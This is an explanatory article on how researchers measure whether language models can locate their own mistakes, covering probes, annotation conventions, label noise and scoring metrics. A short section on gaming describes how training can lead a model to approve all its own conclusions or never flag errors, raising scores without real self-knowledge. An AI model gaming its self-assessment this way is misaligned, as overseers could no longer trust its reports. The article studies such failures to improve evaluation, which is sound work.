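# Measuring whether a language model knows where its own mistakes are

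## What it means for a model to know where it went wrong

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers often mix true and false statements, and the false ones read as smoothly as the true ones. Error localization is the task of identifying which part of an answer is wrong. Researchers measure how well models do this on their own output because readers could check much less if they knew where to look, and because a model that could find its own mistakes might be able to fix them without help.

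Suppose a model answers a question about Charles Darwin with "Darwin sailed on HMS Beagle from 1831 to 1839 and published On the Origin of Species in 1859." The year 1839 is wrong, because the Beagle returned in 1836. Detecting the error means judging that the answer contains something false. Locating it means picking out "1839". Correcting it means replacing "1839" with "1836".

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might judge the sentence false but wrongly point to 1859 as the error. It might correctly point to 1839 but be unable to supply the right date. It might also get the year right on a second attempt by answering the question afresh, without identifying the wrong year.

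In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) found that older models detected and corrected their own errors at very different rates on 500 of the more complex problems from a set of grade-school math questions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong (82%) but fixed only 45 (27%). Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku labeled 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong (10%) but fixed 43 (29%). Li suspects that some models fix errors by accident when they solve the problem again. However, Li computed the detection rates on wrong solutions only, so a model that labeled every solution as wrong would have scored 100%.

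### What there is to read

Models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). At each point, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system then picks one token, typically by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

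In the Darwin answer, the model assigned a probability to every possible next token before it wrote the year the voyage ended. If we treat each year as a single token for simplicity, the model may have given 1839 a probability of 0.9, or it may have given 1839 a probability of 0.35 and 1836 a probability of 0.30. The finished sentence looks the same in both cases.

A model computes its hidden states between reading the text and producing the probabilities. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. The hidden states are these lists, one for each token at each layer. Jurafsky and Martin describe this as a column of layers for each token in a transformer, the most widely used network design. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) give 4,096 and 12,288 as typical list lengths. The layers also bring in information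 from earlier tokens, so the numbers at "1839" can reflect the question and everything the model has written up to then. A single number rarely means anything on its own, but patterns across many of them can carry information about what the model has read.

Researchers have four main ways to measure what a model knows about its errors. Each requires choosing a unit of output to judge, such as a token, a span of text, a line of code, a claim or a reasoning step. The most direct method is to ask the model to mark the wrong units, and each unit it marks is called a flag. Researchers can also compute token confidence from the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens as it wrote, without asking it anything. Low confidence in a token can be a warning of an error, but it can also mean only that there were several good ways to word the sentence. A third method uses a probe, a small classifier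 that predicts from the model's hidden states whether a unit or answer is wrong. Researchers train the probe on examples they have already labelled right or wrong. Finally, they can ask the model for its stated confidence, which is the probability it gives that each unit is right.

Measures based on token probabilities, stated confidence and hidden states may well disagree. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that each contains information the previous one lacks. If so, stated confidence should help predict whether a model catches an error even when token probabilities are already known, and hidden states should improve the prediction further, because the model reports only part of its internal evaluation.

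### Three claims that people run together

"The model knows where its mistakes are" might mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence. It might mean that someone can predict the mistakes from the model's internals, that the model can report them, or that the model has privileged access to them, meaning that it has information about its own correctness that an outside observer of equal ability lacks.

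A successful probe supports the claim about prediction, although it relies on training examples labelled by people who already had the right answers. A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with error. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) trained classifiers on hidden states to distinguish reasoning they had tampered with from reasoning they had left alone. Accuracy was highest, at 0.996, when the tampering was a paraphrase meant to preserve the content, so the classifier was apparently detecting a change of style. Even where hidden states do predict correctness, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) lists the visible text and the difficulty of the question as simpler explanations to test.

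Being able to predict a model's mistakes from its internals doesn't mean the model can report them. The philosopher Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes the information a model contains, the information that shapes what it does, and the information available to it when it assesses itself. Agolli cites an experiment by Orgad and colleagues as evidence of a gap between the first and the third. A probe separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model's own assessment scored 0.74. The experiment covered one model and one set of questions, and it tested whether answers were right, so it doesn't directly measure whether a model can locate its mistakes.

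Information can also guide behavior. Agolli cites work by Kumaran and colleagues, who measured a model's confidence from its token probabilities and then gave it contrary advice. The model readily changed its answer when its confidence was below a certain level, and otherwise kept it. A model could in principle act on a signal like this even if it could not use the signal to assess itself. Agolli adds that nobody has yet shown all of this happening together in a current system.

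A correct report doesn't establish privileged access. Our model might flag 1839 because models often get the end dates of voyages wrong. Any reader could do the same, since the model would be relying on a surface difficulty cue, a visible feature of the question or text that predicts errors. The test of privileged access is whether the model does better than an observer with the same visible evidence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results so far as mixed.

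A hypothetical example shows how much the claims differ. A model writes lists of historical voyages with their dates, which are nearly always right for famous ships and nearly always wrong for obscure ones. Its hidden states reflect how common each ship's name was in its training text, along with many other properties of a word. A researcher checks 2,000 of the dates against archives and uses the results to train a probe on the hidden states. The probe then predicts very well which dates are wrong.

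The researcher next asks the model which of its dates are wrong. It always answers that they are all correct, because its earlier training rewarded confident replies, so its answer carries no information about the errors. A different model of equal ability then reads the questions and the lists, guesses "wrong" wherever the ship is obscure, and does exactly as well as the probe. The hidden states held only information about the errors that an outsider could get from the ship's name, so the first model has no privileged access either. If the developers trained it to flag every obscure ship, it would do well on a test of flagging but would still have no information about its own errors that the outsider lacks.

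### How a score can rise without better knowledge

That last change is not quite cheating, since the flags would be useful to a reader. Other changes would raise a score without helping anyone. Gaming here means raising a score, on purpose or by accident, without improving the model's knowledge of where its errors are.

One form is optimization by a trained model. When developers reward a score, training strengthens whatever raises it, and knowledge of the errors is only one of the things that can. Agolli considers a reward for agreement between a model's conclusions and its assessment of them. A model can earn this reward by reasoning better, but also by approving whatever it concludes, which makes the agreement perfect and the assessment worthless. Similarly, if a developer penalized the Darwin model for flagging true dates and did nothing else, the easiest way to avoid the penalty would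 be never to flag a date. This can happen without the model intending to deceive.

The other form is accidental inflation, which comes from the evaluator's choices and can affect a model that nobody trained on the score. The evaluator decides which answers go into the test, how large the units are and what counts as a hit. Some made-up numbers from Agolli illustrate this. An agent has reached 1,000 conclusions, 900 of them by bad reasoning, and its self-assessment classifies 920 of the 1,000 correctly. Rejecting every conclusion would have been right 900 times, only 20 fewer. In the 101 cases where the agent kept a conclusion that its self-assessment rejected, the self-assessment was wrong 57 times.

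### Finding mistakes and repairing them

Researchers became interested in whether models can locate their mistakes after self-correction gave disappointing results. In 2023, several methods had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers. This helped with style, but on reasoning problems Huang and colleagues found that models struggled to identify and fix their errors without outside feedback. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked whether models were failing to find errors or to correct them.

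BIG-Bench Mistake is a dataset of 2,186 step-by-step reasoning traces written by Google's PaLM 2. The traces cover five tasks: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic, and closing a sequence of brackets (the "Dyck languages" task). For the first four tasks, at least three people read each trace and marked the first step with a logical mistake. They agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the labelling for the brackets task. A trace can contain a mistake and still reach the correct answer. In one word-sorting trace, the fourth step drops the word "hypochlorite" from the list, but the final answer puts it back in the right place.

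Five models then had to name the first mistaken step or say that there was none, and only an exact match counted. GPT-4 did best, scoring 52.9% overall when it judged the steps one at a time. PaLM 2 was the only model of the five checking its own work. It scored below 25% overall with every prompting method, though it reached 56% on object tracking when it reasoned about each step separately.

To test whether PaLM 2 could correct a mistake, the team gave it the mistake's true location. The model went back to that step, generated a different one and continued from there. As a control, the team had it restart from a random step.

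| Task | GPT-4 finds the mistake, judging step by step (%) | Wrong answers PaLM 2 repairs, true location (%) | Wrong answers PaLM 2 repairs, random location (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 44.3 | 23.5 | 11.8 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 65.3 | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| Logical deduction | 67.7 | 36.9 | 21.6 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 42.7 | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Dyck languages | 44.3 | 18.1 | 5.2 |

The true location clearly helped, but "can correct them" is a generous summary. Most wrong answers stayed wrong, and on four of the tasks a random restart achieved about half the gain or slightly more. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) call the repair "perhaps unsurprising", because continuing from a correct beginning takes only the ability the model used to write the original answer. The source of the location also matters.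 When Li gave models hints from their own attempts at localization, GPT-3.5 Turbo's repairs fell from 27% to 15% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29% to 13%. The third model, from DeepSeek, went from 5 to 8 repairs out of 30, too few to support much of a conclusion.

The dataset also shows how easily scores can be inflated by accident. To find as many mistakes as possible in the annotators' time, Tyen and colleagues chose traces so that 85% had wrong final answers, and they were open about how this affects the scores. They tested whether finding a mistake could predict a wrong final answer, using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged traces that have wrong answers) with recall (the share of traces with wrong answers that are flagged). Flagging every trace gives a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.85 × 1 / 1.85, or about 0.92. The F1 for identifying right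 answers is zero, and averaging the two with weights of 85% and 15% gives 0.78. GPT-4, reading whole traces, scored below that on three of the five tasks.

The headline result is also mostly about models reading someone else's work. GPT-4 was judging PaLM 2's traces, and the authors warn that self-evaluation may give different results. The team also trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes on four tasks and tested it on the fifth, holding out each task in turn. On four of the five tasks, it beat the large PaLM 2 at locating the large model's own mistakes. The comparison is uneven, because the small model was trained for the job and the large one had only three examples in its prompt. Still, if the large model had privileged access to its own errors, it wasn't enough to make up the difference.

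*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) still takes the finding as a premise, but later results differ. Von Recum and colleagues ran the same test on newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o3 scored between 64% and 92% depending on the task, against 17% to 62% for GPT-4, which matches what Tyen's team found when they showed GPT-4 whole traces. But GPT-4 had already reached 91% on object tracking when it reasoned about each step separately, so some of the apparent progress comes from the prompt. Samanta and colleagues report that larger models can often find the first error in their own reasoning if they write it in discrete steps, while *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still struggled to spot errors in students' solutions.

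## Deciding where the mistake is

All of these scores depend on a reference that says which units are wrong. The reference seems obvious for the Darwin answer, where the year should be 1836. It is less obvious when one mistake makes later steps wrong, when the mistake is an omission, or when a programmer could fix a bug in either of two places. Whoever makes the reference has to decide how to handle these cases, and the decision can change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

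### One mistake or four

Suppose a model calculates how much money a school will have left in its budget after buying stationery. At step 4, the model multiplies 120 by 3 and gets 320 instead of 360.

| Step | What the model writes | Correct result | Origin label | Affected-unit label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pens: 14 boxes × 12 = 168 | 168 | right | right |
| 2 | Exercise books: 6 packs × 20 = 120 | 120 | right | right |
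| 3 | Cost of pens: 168 × £2 = £336 | £336 | right | right |
| 4 | Cost of exercise books: 120 × £3 = £320 | £360 | **wrong** | **wrong** |
| 5 | Pens and books: £336 + £320 = £656 | £696 | right | **wrong** |
| 6 | Staplers: 9 × £7 = £63 | £63 | right | right |
| 7 | Delivery: 4 parcels × £5 = £20 | £20 | right | right |
| 8 | All goods: £656 + £63 = £719 | £759 | right | **wrong** |
| 9 | Budget: 25 pupils × £40 = £1,000 | £1,000 | right | right |
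| 10 | Left over: £1,000 − £719 − £20 = £261 | £221 | right | **wrong** |

Steps 5, 8 and 10 are false only because they rely on an earlier mistake. The sum of 336 and 320 is 656, but the pens and books don't cost £656. Origin labels mark only the step where the mistake begins, so the base rate (the share of all units labelled wrong) is 10%. Affected-unit labels also mark every step that is false as a result, which raises the base rate to 40%.

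A model that flags only step 4 has perfect precision with either kind of label, since step 4 is wrong under both. Its recall is 1 with origin labels but 0.25 with affected-unit labels, because it misses three of the four wrong steps. A model that flags steps 4, 5, 8 and 10 has perfect recall with either kind, but its precision is 0.25 with origin labels. A model that flags only the final £261, because it looks too high, scores the same with affected-unit labels as the model that flags only step 4, the faulty multiplication.

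AUROC also depends on which labels are used. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong unit gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. If a detector gives step 4 a high score and every other step the same low one, its AUROC is 1 with origin labels. With affected-unit labels, it falls to 0.625 because 18 of the 24 pairs of a wrong step and a right step are ties.

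Someone repairing the calculation needs to know where the error began, since restarting from step 8 would keep it. A reader who wants to copy one figure needs to know that £719 is wrong too. Origin labels seem better for measuring whether a model knows where it went wrong, provided the evaluator excludes inherited errors from scoring. Counting a flag on step 5 as a false alarm would penalize the model for flagging a figure that is wrong.

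Published datasets differ on this. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, labels only the earliest error, because a later step can make sense in itself and still belong to a wrong line of reasoning. *MathDebugger* (2025) also discards the consequences of the first violation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) cuts each solution off after its first wrong step. That would shorten the solution to the stationery problem to four steps and avoid any argument about step 5. But the wrong step would then always come last, and a detector might learn to flag whichever step comes last.

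Other datasets count inherited errors as mistakes. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) treats a step that builds on a mistake as wrong, and a step that corrects it or starts a sound new approach as right. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, makes an exception for steps that only restate earlier reasoning. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) may have the most useful arrangement. It gives steps that inherit a mistake a separate label, "accumulation error", so an evaluator can compute the score with or without counting them as mistakes.

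Even a single set of instructions can contain conflicting rules. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to mark wrong tokens in mathematical solutions and wrote a rubric for human annotators. Under one rule, annotators mark both errors when one causes the other. Under a later rule, they mark the downstream step only if it adds an independent error. In the stationery problem, annotators would mark four steps as wrong under the first rule and one under the second.

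### Mistakes with no single place

Omissions are even harder to locate. Suppose a model is asked whose papers introduced natural selection at the Linnean Society in 1858, and it answers "Charles Darwin's." The answer leaves out Alfred Russel Wallace but contains no false word to flag. For *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, a competition on finding false spans of text, Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) told annotators to highlight the fewest characters that someone would have to edit or delete to make the answer correct. Wallace's name can be added without editing or deleting anything, so annotators following this rule would have nothing to highlight. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) label errors in solutions to physics problems. They don't count a missing proof as an error in itself, but if the next step is wrong, they label that step.

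When a claim states a false relation between two real things, the mistake could be marked in several places. "Darwin wrote The Malay Archipelago" names a real man and a real book, but Wallace wrote the book. An annotator could mark "Darwin", the title or "wrote". "Darwin" is the natural choice if the question was who wrote the book, but in a biography of Darwin the natural choice is the title. Treating the whole claim as the unit of annotation avoids this problem but locates the mistake less precisely.

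Programs raise the same difficulty. Suppose one line stores a price in pence and a later line adds a delivery charge in pounds. Converting either figure makes the program pass its tests. If the earlier line is the reference location and the model flags the later one, the model is scored as having made one false flag and one miss, even though a programmer could fix the bug at the line it flagged. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for the first token at which a model's answer left a correct path. They couldn't identify one in 43.3% of failed programs, compared with 6.7% of failed mathematics problems.

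One remedy is to accept near misses. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts an answer within one step of the label, because an annotator could reasonably place many mathematical errors at either of two neighbouring steps. This is fair to the model, but a random guess is more likely to fall within a three-step window than on a single step, so the chance level needs to be recalculated.

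### Where the labels come from

Human annotation is the usual standard, but people agree much better on whether an answer contains a mistake than on where it is. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read the same 18 solutions to very hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as agreement. In the main study, human labels and labels from a debate between two models had the error at the same step in 51% of the cases where both gave a step. Tyen's annotators had agreed almost perfectly, but on tasks like word sorting. The reference answers that experts rely on can also be wrong. Of 99 questions that Yeadon's team examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

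When annotators mark spans of text, they can also disagree about how much to mark. Vázquez and colleagues took answers in 14 languages and had at least three people mark the mistakes in each, using Wikipedia as the authority. To measure agreement, they found the share of annotators who had marked each character, averaged over every character that anyone had marked. Suppose three annotators notice the same mistake in the Darwin answer, but two mark "1839" and the third marks "from 1831 to 1839". Between them they have marked 17 characters, and their agreement is (4 + 4 + 17) / (3 × 17), or 0.49.

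That is the figure for the English test answers. Spanish scored 0.51, Chinese 0.58 and Italian 0.87. The measure is fairly lenient, since three annotators who marked entirely different text would still score 0.33. Scores fall as the number of annotators grows, and English, Spanish and Chinese had more of them, but the team found that this didn't explain all of the disagreement. Agreement also falls when annotators are asked for more detail. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which covers answers about images, agreement on spans fell from 0.42 to 0.31 when annotators also had to agree on the type of error.

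The organizers of the competition settled disagreements by majority vote, which in the Darwin example leaves only "1839". They also used a second score that takes the minority's marks into account by comparing a system's probability for each character with the share of annotators who marked it. Under both scores, a competitor can gain by learning the annotators' habits. In *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025) noticed that annotators had often left misspellings unmarked, such as "Stoveren" for "Staveren", so the team stopped looking for misspellings. That was sensible in a competition, but any gain in score came from reporting fewer mistakes.

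Web-checked entity labels cost much less to produce. A model picks out the names, dates and numbers in an answer, searches for each and labels it as supported or not. The method suits facts rather than reasoning. It can mark a true but obscure detail as unsupported because the search finds nothing. It can also miss the error in the sentence about The Malay Archipelago if it checks only that the man and the book exist.

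Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, audited a similar method on whole claims. One model wrote 100 claims about 20 people, and another compared each claim with the person's Wikipedia article and labelled 20 of the claims as contradicted. The researchers read those 20 and overturned 15 of the labels. They didn't recheck the claims labelled as supported, so the number of errors the second model missed is unknown. The sample is small, but an automatic judge that is wrong about most of the errors it reports is a poor basis for measurement.

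Simple text matching had similar problems in the same study. On 100 trivia questions, it marked 14 of one model's answers wrong, but four of these were right and the researchers excluded another as disputed. For example, it rejected "Hazell" because the answer key had "James Hazell". As Meyer's team point out, when a model is highly confident in a right answer that has been marked wrong, the result looks exactly like overconfidence.

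Agreement among stronger models can also substitute for human work. Tan and colleagues had four models each name the first wrong token, and accepted a location if at least two agreed. At least two chose exactly the same token in 57% of failed programs, 74% of failures to follow instructions and 56% of failed mathematics problems. When choices within three tokens of each other also counted as agreement, these rates rose to between 87% and 89%. Human annotators approved between 86% and 97% of the locations accepted under this looser rule.

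These figures are weaker than they sound. Two out of four isn't a majority, and the human annotators were checking a proposed location, which is easier than finding one. The tolerance can also hide disagreement about short facts. If each year is one token, then "1831" and "1839" in the Darwin answer are two tokens apart, so a model that marked the correct year as the mistake would count as agreeing with one that marked the wrong year.

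Evaluators can instead edit a failed program as little as possible until it passes its tests, then label the edited lines as wrong. This bases the label on a checkable result, but the tests may be incomplete, and the smallest edit may hide a symptom without fixing the cause. If the repair only adds a line, the original program has no wrong line to label. Tan's team set a strict condition of this kind, requiring a replacement token that would put the answer back on a correct path. They couldn't find one for 68% of failures on long tasks with software tools, or for 37% of failed programs. After all their filters, between 17% and 41% of the failures remained, depending on the task. Results from such a set apply to mistakes that can be fixed by replacing a single token, which may not be typical.

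Researchers can avoid having to search for mistakes by inserting them deliberately. Kobus and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write answers and then insert a false detail into each, which gave them about 48,000 examples in four languages. The location of each inserted error is known, but the original answer may contain other errors, and the insertion may turn out to be harmless. People can screen for these problems. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), two native speakers of each language checked the inserted errors, with an average agreement of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they saw the original and the edited text together, so they didn't have to find the error unaided.

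Injected errors have a more basic limitation as a test of self-knowledge, because the model didn't make them. It may detect a planted date because the date differs from the one it would have written. That clue may be missing when the mistake is its own, since the model may well write the same thing again.

### Scoring a model against its own labels

A model's score is hard to interpret when the model helped to make the reference it is scored against. Min and colleagues tested detectors on mathematical solutions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. To make the reference, they had two stronger OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, mark the wrong text, then averaged the marks. They scored GPT-5, o3 and four other models against this average. On one set of 500 problems, GPT-5 had an F1 of 86.7 out of 100 and o3 had 82.0, while the other four ranged from 44.0 to 71.4.

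Suppose GPT-5 and o3 each mark a solution once. A token gets an average of 1 if both mark it and 0.5 if only one does. The team counted a token as wrong when its average was above 0.5, so only tokens that both models marked would count. Each model would then have 100% recall, because it marked every token that counts as wrong. If each marks ten tokens and eight of them are the same, both have a precision of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89, even if all eight shared tokens are actually correct.

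GPT-5 may well be the best of the six at this task, but the comparison can't show by how much. Scoring it against o3's marks alone would at least avoid comparing it with its own marks. The circularity also affects the small detectors that Min's team trained. The outside models supplied the detectors' training labels, and the team weighted those models so that their combined marks matched those of GPT-5 and o3 as closely as possible. Some of a detector's success may therefore come from learning how those two models mark text, such as how much of an equation they include.

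People rated the reference 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science, but they had help from another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and judged finished marks rather than making their own. The test also left out wrong answers in which GPT-5 and o3 found no wrong token, which are probably among the hardest cases.

None of the six models labeled its own solutions. If one had, any mistake it missed would have been marked correct in the reference, and it could have scored 100% while missing most of its errors.

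### What wrong labels do to AUROC

Any labelling method will get some labels wrong. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that the effect on AUROC depends on whether the labelling errors are related to the scores being tested. They studied whole answers, but the argument applies equally to parts of answers.

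Consider first errors that are independent of the score, meaning that among truly right units the mislabelled ones have no higher or lower scores than the rest, and likewise among truly wrong units. Let *p* be the share of units with a "right" label that really are right, and *q* the share of units with a "wrong" label that really are wrong. Their result then simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*p* + *q* − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

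Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a labeller finds all 50 but also marks 50 right claims as wrong. Only 5% of the labels are mistaken, but *q* is 0.5, and *p* is 1. A method with a true AUROC of 0.90 then appears to score 0.70, and one with 0.80 appears to score 0.65. Both scores move toward 0.5, but the better method still scores higher, as it will on average whenever *p* + *q* is more than 1. When errors are rare, even a few mistaken labels can lower the measured AUROC a lot. If only 5 in 20 "wrong" labels were correct, as in Meyer's biographies, and every other label were right, a true 0.90 would look like 0.60. Comparing AUROCs from datasets with different amounts of label noise is therefore risky.

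Labelling errors that correlate with a method's scores can reverse the ranking of methods. For example, a test set might contain a short and a long claim that are right, and a short and a long claim that are wrong. Method A gives error scores of 4 to the short wrong claim, 3 to the long right one, 2 to the long wrong one and 1 to the short right one. It scores the wrong claim higher in three of the four pairs of one wrong and one right claim, so its AUROC is 0.75. Method B gives longer claims higher error scores, and its AUROC is 0.5. If a labeller marks both long claims as wrong and both short ones as right, method B's AUROC rises to 1 and method A's falls to 0.5.

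Santilli and colleagues found a milder version of this in common practice. They compared eight ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, using seven ways of judging whether its answers were right, across four models and four sets of questions. One uncertainty score was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Each of these is below 1, so longer answers tend to look less certain. Several labelling methods were also biased by length. One of them scores an answer by the words it shares, in order, with a reference answer, and lowers the score for extra words. With such labels, using an answer's length as its uncertainty score was competitive with the other methods. When another language model judged the answers instead, length performed worst.

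Santilli's team also collected four human judgments on each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with people most closely. The team recommends using such judges after checking them against human labels for each new task. But the human annotators were told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so a wrong reference answer would mislead them too. The team also warns that using one model both to judge the answers and to supply the uncertainty scores could inflate the result, because its blind spots would affect both.

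Length is the easiest such influence to spot, but there are others. The team note that unusual words can lower a model's confidence and also make a labeller more likely to reject a correct answer. When that happens, the unusual words raise the AUROC of token confidence even on answers that contain no mistake.

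## Scoring the mistakes a model flags

Once an evaluator has decided which units are wrong, scoring a model's flags is mostly counting. Suppose the model that worked out the school's budget flags step 4, the faulty multiplication, and step 5, the sum that uses its result. With origin labels, the model has found the only wrong step but also flagged a right one. With affected-unit labels, both flags are correct, but the model has missed steps 8 and 10.

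| Score | How to calculate it | Origin labels | Affected-unit labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged steps that are wrong | 1/2 | 1 |
| Recall | Share of wrong steps that the model flagged | 1 | 1/2 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Specificity | Share of right steps that the model left unflagged | 8/9 | 1 |
| Intersection over union | Steps both flagged and wrong, divided by steps that are either | 1/2 | 1/2 |

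F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two. Here it is 2/3 with either set of labels, even though the model flagged too much according to one set and too little according to the other. To tell whether a model flags too much or too little, readers need to see precision and recall separately.

Intersection over union is mainly useful for spans of text. In the Darwin answer, the wrong text is "1839", which has four characters. A model that flags "from 1831 to 1839" marks 17 characters, including those four, so it scores 4/17, or 0.24. For a single answer, this score equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two scores rank detectors in the same order, although averages over many answers can rank them differently. Evaluators could instead count any overlap as a hit, but then a model could hit every error in a sentence by flagging the whole sentence, so they would also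 need to report how much text it flagged.

Specificity is the share of correct units that the model doesn't flag, so when errors are rare it can be high even if many of the flags are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a model flags all 50 along with 50 correct ones. Its specificity is about 0.95, but half of its flags are false alarms.

### High scores without finding mistakes

A model can get a recall of 1 by flagging everything. Its precision then equals the base rate *b*, and its F1 is 2*b* / (1 + *b*), which is 0.57 when 40% of units are wrong and 0.18 when 10% are. Changing from origin labels to affected-unit labels in the budget example would therefore triple the F1 of a model that flags everything, although its flags give no information about where the mistake is. The simplest control is to report the flag-everything score for the same units beside the model's own. Another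 is to add recall and specificity and subtract 1. The result is 0 for a model that flags everything or nothing, and 0 on average for one that flags at random, at any rate of flagging.

A model can get high precision by flagging very few claims. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 claims are wrong, and it flags only the one it is most confident is wrong. If that claim is indeed wrong, the model's precision is 1, but its recall is 0.02. Evaluators can remove this advantage by comparing models at the same recall or by having each model flag the same number of claims.

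A detector that flags nothing gets a perfect score on answers that contain no mistakes. Min and colleagues scored wrong and correct solutions separately, which makes this strategy easy to spot. They calculated F1 over tokens for wrong solutions and the share of tokens left unflagged for correct ones. The table shows some of their results on 500 mathematics problems, along with the scores of a detector that never flags anything. They built their trained detectors, called TokenHD, from the Qwen3 models. The number in each detector's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that a model adjusts during training.

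| Detector | F1 on wrong solutions (out of 100) | Tokens left unflagged in correct solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.9 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.5 | 99.8 |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 63.6 | 94.8 |
| TokenHD-8B | 64.6 | 98.7 |

The smallest Qwen3 model does little better than a detector that flags nothing. Training raised its F1 to 63.6 but also raised the share of correct text that the model flagged from about 1% to 5%. In a correct solution of 400 tokens, that would be about 21 false flags instead of four. The two trained detectors have almost the same F1, but the larger one makes a quarter as many false flags in correct solutions. F1 on wrong solutions alone would not show most of this improvement.

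A score based only on wrong solutions would leave out an even larger difference in another of the team's tests. They combined the parameters of a mathematics detector and a programming detector in several ways, then tested the results on mathematics solutions by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two of the combinations had nearly equal F1 scores on wrong solutions (32.9 and 32.1), but the first flagged 73% of the tokens in correct solutions and the second flagged 19%.

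In some comparisons, Min's team adjusted the detectors so that each left about 96% of the tokens in correct solutions unflagged, then compared their F1 on the incorrect solutions. This seems the fairest way to compare detectors that differ in how readily they flag. But the detectors were reading other models' solutions, so their scores don't measure self-knowledge. The scores also depend on the reference from GPT-5 and o3.

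### Naming the first wrong step

In tests of reasoning, the model often has to flag only the first wrong step. Exact match is the share of answers for which it flags the correct step. Signed distance is the number of the flagged step minus the number of the first wrong step. In the budget example, the first wrong step is step 4, so flagging step 6 gives a distance of +2 and flagging step 1 gives −3. Early and late guesses can cancel out in an average, so researchers need to look at the whole distribution.

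For repair, guessing too early is better than guessing too late, because a late guess keeps the mistake. A model that restarts the budget from step 2 redoes some good work but can still get everything right. Some researchers therefore count a location as successful if it leaves a "clean prefix", meaning that there is no mistake before the named step. A model can guarantee this by always naming step 1, but that discards the whole answer. If the first mistake is at step *k* of *n*, a step chosen at random leaves a clean prefix with probability *k*/*n*. For the ten-step budget, that is 40%, while the chance of an exact match is 10%.

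Samanta and colleagues used clean prefixes to test how well models locate errors in their own reasoning. They tested eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families, ranging from 3 to 120 billion parameters. The models answered six sets of questions, three on competition mathematics and one each on arithmetic word problems, common sense and graduate-level science. Each model wrote its solutions one step at a time. When its final answer was wrong, it had to locate the first error under two conditions. In one, the steps were numbered and the model gave the number of the step where the error began. In the other, it saw the same text with the steps run together and had to quote the exact words where the error began.

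The reference came from three Anthropic models, Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The team accepted a step if at least two models gave it, and otherwise took the median of the three answers. All three gave the same step 68% of the time, and their answers were within two steps of each other 86% of the time. Two steps is a wide margin because the median solution had between 5 and 10 steps, depending on the model that wrote it.

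Depending on the model, the flagged step left a clean prefix in 36% to 90% of cases when the steps were numbered and 17% to 67% when they weren't. With numbered steps, the larger models' distances clustered around zero, so they weren't getting clean prefixes just by naming step 1. Smaller models' distances were more spread out, and they more often chose a step after the first error.

The team concluded that structure lets models locate errors more precisely, but much of the difference came from how the models had to report a location. Without numbered steps, they had to quote a passage, and the attempt counted as a failure if a program couldn't find the quote in the solution. Partly because of this, 26.9% of locations were unusable without numbered steps (58% for Qwen 2.5 7B), compared with 0.8% with them. On answers where both methods gave a usable location, the eight models together left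 a clean prefix about 68% of the time with numbered steps and 65% without. The models with at least 14 billion parameters benefited from numbered steps, naming a location that was too late 25% of the time instead of 30%. The differences for the three smaller models vary in direction, and none is distinguishable from zero.

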